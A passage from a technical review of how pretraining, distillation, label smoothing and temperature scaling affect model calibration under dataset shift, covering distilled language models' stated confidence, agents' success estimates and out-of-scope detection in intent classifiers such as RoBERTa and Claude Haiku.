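On MNLI, ESIM's calibration error is more than three times RoBERTa's. On Twitter, the order of ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa by calibration error reverses, although the differences are small. The pretrained models are also only about 3 points more accurate than ESIM on Twitter, compared with 13 to 18 points on MNLI. Pretraining may therefore have improved calibration on MNLI mainly by preventing mistakes.

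The comparison tests pretraining, not distillation. DA is a tenth of ESIM's size but has a lower ECE on MNLI, so the comparison also doesn't show that small models are badly calibrated.

Temperature scaling worked better the closer the fitted temperature was to the best one for the new data. The figures below are for BERT. The last column shows results with label smoothing instead of temperature scaling.

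| Training → shifted data | Fitted temperature | Best temperature for shifted data | ECE, uncorrected (%) | ECE, fitted temperature (%) | ECE, label smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| Quora → Twitter | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 |

Temperature scaling halved BERT's calibration error on MNLI but did not reduce it on HellaSWAG, where BERT was wrong most often and a service would have needed the correction most.

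Label smoothing sets the right class's target probability to 0.9 instead of 1 during training and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. It more than halved BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG and cut RoBERTa's from 11.93% to 2.14%. But on ordinary test data, BERT's ECE rose from 2.5–2.7% to 6.3–10.0%. Label smoothing makes a model less confident in general, which helps calibration on data the model handles badly but not on data it handles well. It also raised RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI, where the model was already fairly well calibrated, from 3.62% to 4.50%.

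### New hospitals, scanners and places

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic shifts than blurred photos or deliberately difficult sentences. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including reading chest X-rays, grading eye disease and identifying wildlife. The shifted test sets came from other hospitals, scanners or places, or contained drawings instead of photos.

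Classifiers fine-tuned from general image models such as CLIP were better calibrated under shift than those trained from random weights, whichever correction the researchers applied. Size does not explain the difference, because larger classifiers trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and networks of the same design were better calibrated when they started from pretrained weights. A specialist's calibration, like its robustness, can therefore come from earlier and broader training.

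The most reliable correction for a single model was a small change to temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one unrelated texture photo for every ten ordinary images used to fit the temperature. They labelled each texture photo with equal probability for every class. A model that is confident about textures then needs a higher temperature, which also makes it less confident about everything else.

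This worked on medical images too, although they look nothing like the textures. It did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for distribution shift. Like label smoothing, however, it often worsened calibration on ordinary data. A developer has to decide how much calibration to give up on familiar inputs to improve it on unfamiliar ones.

Developers who cannot correct a classifier's confidence after training can change how they train it. For classifiers trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks the ECE was half that of ordinary training. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, though, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

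Averaging three models improved calibration further. Under shift, correcting each model with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging worked best. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence when the models disagree.

### What students learn from overconfident teachers

A teacher's probabilities can also affect its student's confidence. Brown and Russell (2026) tested this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, using algebra problems with five possible answers. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with five solved examples in its prompt, and the student was an 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model.

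They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute while processing a problem). A second student then learned from the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

| | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7 | 74.5 | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 26.6 | 48 | 21 |
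| Probe | 50.3 | 52 | 2 |
| Student of the probe | 29.4 | 35.5 | 6 |

The distilled student answers about a quarter of the problems correctly, but its average confidence is almost 50%. It is still less overconfident than its teacher, so it did not fully copy the teacher's confidence. It may have learned too little of the task to do so, since guessing would score 20%.

The probe mainly improved calibration. Its student was hardly more accurate than one trained on the correct answers alone, which scored 29.3%. Training this kind of probe requires labelled problems and the teacher's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. The comparison is coarser than ECE, because overconfidence on some problems can cancel out underconfidence on others. The test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the experiment did not test behaviour under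 shift.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tried a simpler remedy. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 to make it less confident, then distilled it as usual. (This is in addition to the temperature that distillation normally applies to both models.) They report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, and the difference between the two equals average confidence minus accuracy. This makes it possible to work out the average confidence of each model in two of their experiments on CIFAR-100:

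| | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ResNet32x4 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Its student, ShuffleNetV1 | 72.7 | 89.6 | 16.9 |
| Same teacher, softened | 79.4 | 78.8 | 2.9 |
| Student of the softened teacher | 73.7 | 81.9 | 8.7 |
| Teacher WRN-40-2 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 11.2 |
| Its student, WRN-16-2 | 75.3 | 86.5 | 11.1 |
| Same teacher, softened | 75.6 | 77.5 | 3.0 |
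| Student of the softened teacher | 75.9 | 78.0 | 3.6 |

With the original teachers, each student's average confidence is within a point of its teacher's. ShuffleNetV1 is 6.7 points less accurate than its teacher, and its ECE is 7.6 points higher. WRN-16-2 is about as accurate as its teacher and has about the same ECE. When a student copies its teacher's confidence and both models are overconfident, the student's extra calibration error is roughly its shortfall in accuracy:

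ECE_student − ECE_teacher ≈ accuracy_teacher − accuracy_student

Softening the teacher roughly halved the first student's ECE and cut the second's by two thirds. With ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, it also raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points in ten of the eleven teacher-student pairs tested. On ImageNet, one small student scored 68.6% with the original teacher, slightly worse than without a teacher, and 71.6% with the softened teacher.

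Kim and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities p_cal and the hard label y, so that p_T = (1 − k) · p_cal + k · y. Here k measures the overconfidence. Apart from a constant, the distillation loss then becomes

L = (1 − λ + λk) · CE(y, p_S) + λ(1 − k) · CE(p_cal, p_S)

With a distillation weight λ of 0.9 and a k of 0.5, the hard label gets a weight of 0.55 and the calibrated probabilities get 0.45. The more overconfident the teacher, the closer distillation comes to ordinary training on hard labels. This assumes that the teacher puts its excess confidence on the right class, which is reasonable for images it was trained on but less so for new customer messages, which it may misclassify.

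Whether the teacher has to be well calibrated is less clear. Temperatures from 1.5 to 3 all helped, including some that made the teacher underconfident. In the first pair, softening made the teacher worse on another calibration measure, which covers the probabilities of all the classes, while the student improved on it. The benefit may come from softer labels, partly because they offset the complete certainty of the hard labels. Across 17 teachers, the teacher's score on this second measure predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did, but those teachers also differed in other ways.

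All of these results come from ordinary test images.

### Distilled students under shift

Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, measured the calibration of a teacher and its students under shift. They trained on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested on versions with frost, snow and two kinds of blur. The teacher and students had the same architectures as the first pair in the previous table. Some students also trained on images altered by blending two images (mixup) or pasting part of one into another (CutMix). The figures under shift are averages over the four kinds of damage.

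| | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.2 | 6.8 | 55.4 | 15.5 |
| Student, labels only | 70.6 | 12.1 | 51.5 | 20.5 |
| Student, distilled | 71.9 | 9.6 | 52.2 | 17.8 |
| Student, distilled with mixup | 74.7 | 5.1 | 55.4 | 5.3 |
| Student, distilled with CutMix | 74.6 | 3.6 | 52.4 | 12.1 |

The distilled student was worse calibrated than its teacher but better calibrated than the same network trained without a teacher, on both clean and damaged images. The damage raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three by 8 to 9 points, so distillation did not make the student's calibration especially sensitive to image damage.

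However, this distillation was mild, because Mishra and colleagues divided the loss term for matching the teacher by 100, the number of classes. They report that this improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat. Kim and colleagues trained the corresponding student with the term at full strength, and its ECE on clean images was 16.9%, compared with 9.6% for Mishra and colleagues' student, although other training settings also differed.

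Mixup nearly eliminated the effect of the damage on calibration. CutMix had a lower ECE than mixup on clean images but more than twice mixup's ECE on damaged ones, so a developer who chose between them on clean data would have picked the wrong one for this shift. Mixup's advantage may not extend to every shift, since the experiment covers one pair of models and four kinds of damage. In Zhang and colleagues' ShiftKD benchmark, adding mixup to distillation raised accuracy by 1.9 points on DomainNet but lowered it by about 1 point on PACS.

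In these experiments, only the student received the altered images. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) also had the teacher label blended images, which it had never trained on. The teacher's outputs on them largely reflected confusion, yet the students' overconfidence fell to about a tenth of the baseline's on CIFAR and ImageNet. The researchers also found that calibration passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy, so a rise in the student's accuracy is not evidence that its confidence is better calibrated.

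In ShiftKD, Zhang and colleagues also report that students with higher accuracy on the shifted data tended to have a lower ECE there. They call this correlation strong in the text but weak in the figure caption, so its strength is uncertain. It could arise even if the more accurate students were no better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence. If all the students had the same average confidence, and it was too high, each extra point of accuracy would lower the ECE by about a point. ECE on the validation data, which came from the training domains, was a poor predictor of accuracy on the shifted data.

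The same arithmetic suggests that a student's confidence will become much less reliable than its teacher's when a shift widens the accuracy gap between them. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the distilled student trailed its teacher in accuracy by 7.3 points on clean images but only 3.2 on damaged ones, so there was little reason for the difference in calibration to grow. HANS widened the accuracy gap for Stacey and Rei's DistilRoBERTa student. If that student kept its teacher's confidence on HANS, its ECE would be about 15 points higher than the teacher's. Stacey and Rei measured only accuracy, so this is a prediction.

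*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk for agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. A method fitted to estimate the teacher's reliability will overestimate that of a weaker student, which fails in situations the teacher would handle. The student's early mistakes also lead it into situations the teacher rarely encounters. The survey calls this the calibration-transfer gap and finds that researchers have hardly tested it.

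A confidence threshold chosen for the teacher is therefore unsafe for the student. A developer should choose a new one using the student's answers, and repeat this with newly labelled examples when the inputs change. Better calibration will not make up for the student's lower accuracy. Huang points out that some methods give a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a weak student, the guarantee still holds, but the lists can become too long to be useful. Similarly, if the threshold is fixed, correcting the student's overconfidence sends more requests to a person or a larger model, which reduces the savings from distillation.

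## Distilled language models: stated confidence and actual success

A classifier gives every label a probability, but a language model that writes out its answer doesn't give a single probability that the answer is right. Researchers estimate this probability in three main ways.

Token probability estimates a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote. This doesn't require generating extra answers, but many companies that sell access to models don't provide the probabilities, and long answers need a correction for their length. It also measures confidence in a specific wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" can get a low confidence score for an answer it gives every time.

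Verbal confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, such as "Confidence: 0.85". It works with any model and takes almost no extra compute, but models tend to write high, round numbers.

To measure agreement across samples, a developer asks the model the same question several times. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and the developer has to group answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. If the model makes the same mistake every time, this method gives the wrong answer a confidence of 1.0.

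How well calibrated a model appears depends on how its confidence is measured. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the stated confidence of five open models with probes trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. On factual and logic questions, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was 17 to 18 points lower than that of the confidence the models stated after answering. On maths, it was 6 points lower. A model can therefore contain information about its own mistakes that its stated confidence does not reflect.

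### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own answers, can also train the student's verbal confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, a Salesforce study, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes students overconfident. They studied self-distillation, where the same model acts as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains help, such as a correct solution. The two differ only in the information they have, so the argument doesn't depend on the student being smaller than the teacher.

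The study covers two versions of the method. SDFT gives the teacher a correct solution from the dataset, and SDPO gives it one of the student's own successful attempts. Every answer ends with a stated confidence, and the training loss includes those tokens. A model given a correct solution can reasonably state a confidence near 1. Training pushes the student to match that confidence, but in use the student will have only the question.

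The paper's optimism-bias proposition makes this precise. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the same model's chance when its prompt also contains the help z. Suppose that, averaged over the help provided, the teacher's chance is never below the student's and is higher on at least some questions. Then

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

Confidence that is well calibrated for a teacher that sees the solution is too high, on average, for a student that doesn't. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly on its own and 95% when given the solution, a confidence of 0.95 is well calibrated for the teacher but 55 percentage points too high for the student.

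The bias comes from how developers choose the help they give the teacher. If they drew it at random from everything that might accompany a question, including misleading hints, the teacher's chances of success would on average equal the student's. But they pick correct solutions and successful attempts because those teach the task best.

The proposition compares the two chances at a single moment. Training also makes the student better at the task, so its confidence and accuracy can both rise. The proposition therefore can't show whether distillation will widen the gap between them.

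### Did distillation increase overconfidence?

Zhang and colleagues write that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence, but their results on the tasks used for training show the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on multiple-choice chemistry questions or on requests that require choosing and calling a software tool. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

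| | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, before distillation | 31.0 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 49.1 | 97.2 | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| Chemistry, SDPO | 80.6 | 93.5 | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Tool use, before distillation | 64.7 | 97.1 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 67.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Tool use, SDPO | 66.2 | 97.3 | 31.1 | 29.8 |

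(ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, so one of the last two figures in the bottom row must be slightly off.)

Before distillation, the model's stated confidence on chemistry questions was about 90%, but it answered fewer than a third of them correctly. SDFT raised its average confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, so overconfidence fell. In all eight combinations of model, task and method, including those with Olmo, confidence rose while both overconfidence and ECE fell. Overconfidence was still severe after distillation.

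Some of the certainty may also come from the prompt format. In the tool task, the solution that SDFT gives the teacher ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. Removing that line would show how much of the effect comes from knowing the answer.

For a service that passes doubtful answers to a person, the average matters less than whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT lowered this figure from 40% to 9% because the model then gave nearly every answer the same confidence, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. This was the worst of the eight combinations, but the figure rose in six of them.

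### Training on the student's own success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, CaOPD, changes only the confidence that the student learns to state:

1. The student attempts each training question eight times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. If three are right, the success rate is 0.375.
2. The developer writes this rate over the stated confidence, both in the student's answer and in the solution shown to the teacher.
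3. Distillation continues as usual. The reasoning comes before the confidence in each answer, so the change barely affects how the student learns to reason.

One attempt per question would not be enough, because the only possible targets would be 0 and 1. In the experiments, students trained with four or fewer attempts per question remained overconfident, and using more than eight helped little further. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the remedy adds almost no computation there.

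With SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's average confidence fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 22.8%, because the student was too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. On chemistry, SDFT lowered confidence too far, to an average of 38.2% against an accuracy of 50.0%, although ECE fell from 48.6% to 26.6%. The student also gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones more often. On tool use, it did so in 56% of pairs, up from 9%.

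With the remedy, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary distillation, or higher. Two alternatives that use reinforcement learning and penalise badly calibrated answers were less accurate. On chemistry, their expected calibration error was 14 to 15%, close to the 14.1% for SDPO with the remedy, but their accuracy was 62 to 66%, compared with 80.3%.

Developers of services without an automatic checker can have the teacher, which has seen the solution, write a reference answer, and then count how many of the student's attempts match it. On chemistry, this gave an expected calibration error of 27.1%, almost the same as the 26.6% with a checker. Comparing the student's attempts only with each other would be riskier, because eight identical wrong answers would set the target confidence at 1.

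Understated confidence also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest using small students to answer easy requests and pass the rest to a larger model. Their example student has 0.6 billion parameters, is right about 58% of the time and states an average confidence of about 0.3. They describe this confidence as a faithful signal of the student's limits, but it is about 28 points too low, so such a service would send the larger model many requests that the student would have answered correctly.

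They also gave the chemistry test to 12 general models from 2025 and early 2026, without training them on the task. The models' calibration ranged from very good to very bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 83.8% of the questions, with an average confidence of 83.8% and an ECE of 2.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 71.9%, with an average confidence of 99.7%. Qwen3-8B, trained on the task with SDPO and the remedy, was more accurate than every general model except Claude Opus 4.6, and only three had a lower ECE. But its training questions came from the same dataset as its test questions.

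### Students tested on the other task

To test the students out of distribution, Zhang and colleagues gave the chemistry test to students trained on tool use, and the tool-use test to students trained on chemistry. All of these students were trained with SDFT.

| ECE (%) | Before distillation | Ordinary, same task | Ordinary, other task | With remedy, same task | With remedy, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
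| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 26.6 | 35.8 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | 49.2 | 42.9 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 37.1 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | 32.4 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 30.7 |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | 36.7 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 17.7 | 32.0 |

The claim that distillation increases overconfidence has some support on tasks the student wasn't trained on. Ordinary distillation on one task raised all four expected calibration errors (ECEs) on the other. The clearest case is Olmo, whose confidence on chemistry questions rose from 83.1% to 90.3% after training on tool use, while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%. On tool use itself, accuracy had improved, which hid the effect.

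The other three increases are about a point each, too small to rely on. The tool accuracies in these experiments are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 requests, so one answer would change accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The remedy lowered ECE in every row, but it carried over better from tool use to chemistry than in the other direction. Qwen3-8B trained on tool use stated an average confidence of 69.9% on tool requests and 33.4% on chemistry questions, where it was less accurate. However, it was no better than the ordinary student at giving right chemistry answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so its lower confidence reflected the difficulty of the subject more than that of each question. When Qwen3-8B was trained on chemistry, the correction mostly disappeared on tool requests. It stated an average confidence of 38.2% on chemistry questions but 95.4% on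 tool requests, close to the 97.1% it had stated before any training, and it got 64.7% of the tool requests right.

A developer who corrects a student's confidence on one kind of request therefore can't assume the correction will hold for another. Training on the second task with the remedy helped, but not reliably. Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on chemistry fell to 12.6% when it trained on tool use first and chemistry second. When Olmo trained on chemistry first and tool use second, it was underconfident on tool use, with an average confidence of 42.7% and an accuracy of 67.6%.

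### DeepSeek-R1 and its student

Users also judge a model's confidence by its wording. "It must be 12" sounds more certain than "it might be 12", though neither gives a probability. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its written reasoning.

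They had another language model rate how decisive the wording of each reasoning step was, from 0 to 1. They then estimated the model's internal confidence from how strongly its next-token probabilities favoured the leading candidates. The faithfulness of a step is

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the decisiveness and C the internal confidence. To score a dataset, they averaged faithfulness over the range of confidence that the model actually used.

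The student was more decisive and had higher internal confidence than its teacher on both datasets, although the teacher was more accurate. The faithfulness scores don't show this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the student scored 0.785 and the teacher 0.736, even though the student answered only 6.3% of the questions correctly. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, the student scored 0.766 and the teacher 0.769. A developer who looked only at these scores would wrongly conclude that the student was at least as good as its teacher.

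In a hypothetical example, one step has a decisiveness of 0.5 and an internal confidence of 0.6, and another has a decisiveness of 0.8 and an internal confidence of 0.9. Both have a faithfulness of 0.9, but the second sounds much more certain, so it is more misleading if both are equally likely to be wrong. Faithfulness can't replace calibration because it measures whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence, not whether the answer is right.

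The comparison can't show that distillation made the student more decisive than its teacher, because the two models also differ in size and base model. Gani and colleagues also used only one of their three measures of internal confidence here, and the measures often gave different results. Over the whole study, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with agreement across samples.

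A better test of the training itself is to compare students with the models they started from. Gani and colleagues did this for two other models that researchers had trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The results on SuperGPQA were:

| | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.602 |
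| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.682 |

Both models became much less decisive, with more hesitation and self-correction in their reasoning. But their internal confidence changed far less, and Llama's even rose.

The 8-billion-parameter student showed the reverse when Gani and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the same base. The student's wording was more decisive and its internal confidence lower, so its wording matched its confidence more closely. Its faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning therefore used more decisive wording in one comparison and less decisive wording in two others, so a developer can't predict a student's tone from its teacher alone.

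### Full probabilities or only the top choice

The student's training targets also affect its confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student trained on all three probabilities minimizes its loss by reproducing them. If it is trained only on the teacher's top choice, it minimizes its loss by giving that token a probability of 1, even though the token is right only 60% of the time. A student that did this would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

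Training on text that the teacher generated can have a different effect from training on its full probabilities. If the developer samples the text in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, a token to which the teacher assigns a 60% probability appears about 60% of the time, and the average target is the same as with full probabilities. But if the developer always takes the most likely token, the text doesn't reflect the teacher's uncertainty.

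Training on a teacher's full probabilities preserves its calibration only if the student can match them. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, without adding the actual next token as a target. As the teachers improved, the students matched their probabilities less closely in every case, as measured by KL divergence. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a student that was worse at predicting text. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which depends on both a model's size and how well it can learn from its data.

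### Agents that take many steps

An agent needs to estimate how likely its whole task is to succeed, and confidence in single steps is a poor substitute. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time. In practice, failures are not independent, because each step builds on the ones before it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the 2026 review that named the calibration-transfer gap, also defines it formally. Take a method that estimates, from what an agent has done so far, the chance that it will finish its task, and suppose the method is calibrated for the teacher. The gap for a student is

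Δ = sup_c | E[Y | R̂ = c] − c |

where R̂ is the estimated chance of success, Y is 1 if the student finishes the task and 0 if it fails, and the supremum picks out the confidence level c with the largest error. For example, suppose the method gives 0.8 once an agent has found the right file, and the teacher does finish 80% of such tasks. If the student finishes only half of them, the gap is at least 0.3.

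On-policy distillation might reduce this gap, because the student trains in situations it reaches itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls the question untested. None of the review's 120 core papers measured how accurate estimates of final success are when a distilled student carries out the task. The Salesforce results are a reason for caution, since students that trained on their own tool calls still stated an average confidence of 97% or more unless the developers corrected the target.

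A developer could test this with existing methods by having the student carry out a set of tasks, recording its confidence at several points in each, and comparing these figures with how often it finished. The review includes an experiment of this kind on four models, though not on distilled students. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than counting the steps taken so far. Combining all the points into one calibration score also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks, so the developer should score early and late steps separately.

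## Intent classifiers: recognising requests outside the service's scope

An intent classifier sorts customer messages into a fixed list of intents, but some customers will ask for things the service doesn't offer. The classifier has no score for "none of these", so if someone asks a banking service how their sports teams are doing, it must still pick a banking intent. It may also be confident in its choice, because every training example had a right answer on the list and so it never learned to be unsure about other requests.

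### Ways to let a classifier decline

The developer can add an out-of-scope class and train it on examples. Examples are hard to collect because the class covers everything the service doesn't do. When Larson and colleagues built CLINC150, their dataset of 150 intents, they asked crowd workers to write out-of-scope requests, and only about 69% of the requests they got were out of scope. BERT recognised 40.3% of the out-of-scope test requests with 100 out-of-scope requests in its training data, and 59.2% with 250. Screening requests first with a separate yes-or-no classifier worked less well, recognising at most 46.5%.

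A service can decline requests when its classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, a method that needs no out-of-scope training examples. BERT caught 52.3% of out-of-scope requests this way. The method was erratic with some other classifiers. For example, Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, caught 31.2% with 100 training examples per intent and 1.0% with 50.

A distance method compares the classifier's internal representation of a request with those of its training examples, and declines if the request is too far from all of them. The service can also pass doubtful requests to a larger model, which decides whether they fit any of the intents.

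All these methods make two kinds of error. A miss is an out-of-scope request that the classifier assigns to one of its intents, and a false alarm is an in-scope request that the service declines. Larson and colleagues consider misses worse, because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm only prompts the user to try again.

### RoBERTa and Claude Haiku on CLINC150

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a specialist model, RoBERTa, with a general one, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the CLINC150 test set, which has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 15,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope examples. Haiku was used zero-shot, with a prompt that listed the intents and allowed it to answer "out of scope". RoBERTa was trained on human labels and not distilled from Haiku, so the comparison is not evidence about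 distillation.

The paper reports in-scope accuracy, recall (the share of out-of-scope requests caught) and F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of declined requests that really were out of scope. These are enough to work out the number of false alarms. If TP is the number of out-of-scope requests caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), so FP = 2·TP / F1 − 2·TP − FN

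For RoBERTa, this gives 1,162 / 0.730 − 1,162 − 419 ≈ 11. For Haiku, it gives 1,712 / 0.850 − 1,712 − 144 ≈ 158.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy (%) | 96.0 | 89.2 |
| Out-of-scope requests caught (%) | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| F1 for out-of-scope requests (%) | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Misses, out of 1,000 | 419 | 144 |
| False alarms, out of 4,500 | 11 | 158 |
| In-scope requests given the wrong intent | 169 | 328 |
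| All errors, out of 5,500 | 599 | 630 |

RoBERTa misses almost three times as many out-of-scope requests as Haiku but wrongly declines only about a fourteenth as many in-scope ones. Part of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. RoBERTa declined a request only when the out-of-scope class scored highest. Making it also decline whenever its confidence is low would catch more out-of-scope requests but cause more false alarms. Rodrigues and Vas did not try this, so it is unclear how many out-of-scope requests RoBERTa would miss at a threshold that also produced 158 false alarms.

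RoBERTa's better pretraining did not help much. Its recall was 58.1%, about the same as the 59.2% BERT reached in 2019 with the same number of out-of-scope examples.

### When the specialist makes fewer errors

Which model is better for a service depends on how many of its requests are out of scope. Let p be that share. RoBERTa gets 4.0% of in-scope requests wrong and misses 41.9% of out-of-scope ones, while Haiku gets 10.8% wrong and misses 14.4%. Suppose a miss costs c times as much as any error on an in-scope request. The two models cost the same when

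0.040(1 − p) + 0.419cp = 0.108(1 − p) + 0.144cp

0.275cp = 0.068(1 − p)

p = 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.275c)

If a miss counts the same as any other error (c = 1), the break-even share of out-of-scope requests is 0.068 / 0.343, or about 20%. RoBERTa makes fewer errors than Haiku below that share and more above it. In the test set, 18% of requests are out of scope, so the two models are nearly tied overall. If a miss counts five times as much, the break-even share falls to 0.068 / 1.443, or about 5%.

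The second figure is probably too favourable to Haiku. It treats a wrong intent on an in-scope request as a minor error, but the user gets a wrong response, just as with a miss. Haiku makes 159 more of these errors than RoBERTa, and 147 more false alarms. If wrong intents are also weighted five times as heavily as false alarms, Haiku's extra weighted error per in-scope request is (5 × 159 + 147) / 4,500 = 0.209, and the break-even share is 0.209 / (0.209 + 1.375), or about 13%.

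The share of out-of-scope messages in a real service can be well above any of these figures. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used test messages from live chatbots, and about 68% of those from an online gaming service were out of scope. A developer should therefore use real traffic to estimate this share and to measure both models' error rates.

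The calculation also leaves out the time and money needed to run the models. RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request on local hardware. Haiku typically took 981 milliseconds, about 400 times as long, and one request in 20 took it about 1.8 seconds or more. Haiku cost $0.25 per thousand requests, which is cheap for most businesses, but the delay could matter in a voice service.

### New intents, flight requests and noisy speech

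Rodrigues and Vas also divided the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each. They trained RoBERTa on the first app and tested it on both. It scored 96.8% on the first and 0% on the second. Haiku, which received each app's list of intents, scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second.

RoBERTa scored 0% because it had no output for any of the second app's intents. The score shows that RoBERTa needs retraining for a new list of intents, not that it misunderstood the requests. Measuring how many of these requests it could recognise as out of scope would have been more informative. A small model can take on new intents without retraining if it compares each request with stored examples. Rodrigues and Vas tested such a method with five examples per intent, and it got 64.2% of the whole CLINC150 test set right, compared with 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Haiku.

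Distillation can turn a teacher that accepts new labels into a student limited to a fixed set. The teacher in *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) reads the text of 60 labels and scores how well each describes a request. Its student has one output for each label, so it processes the request once instead of making 60 comparisons. A developer could add a label to the teacher by writing its name, but would have to retrain the student.

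The specialist, RoBERTa, did much better on ATIS, a set of requests about air travel, scoring 95.9% to Haiku's 84.1%. Even a simple classifier based on word counts (TF-IDF with logistic regression) scored 95.2%. About 71% of the test requests have the same label, "flight", and some of the others have combined labels such as "flight+airfare". Haiku often answered with a plausible combination that was not the one in the dataset. Part of the gap is therefore due to the dataset's labelling conventions, which the specialists could learn from almost 5,000 training examples. A few examples in Haiku's prompt would probably narrow the gap.

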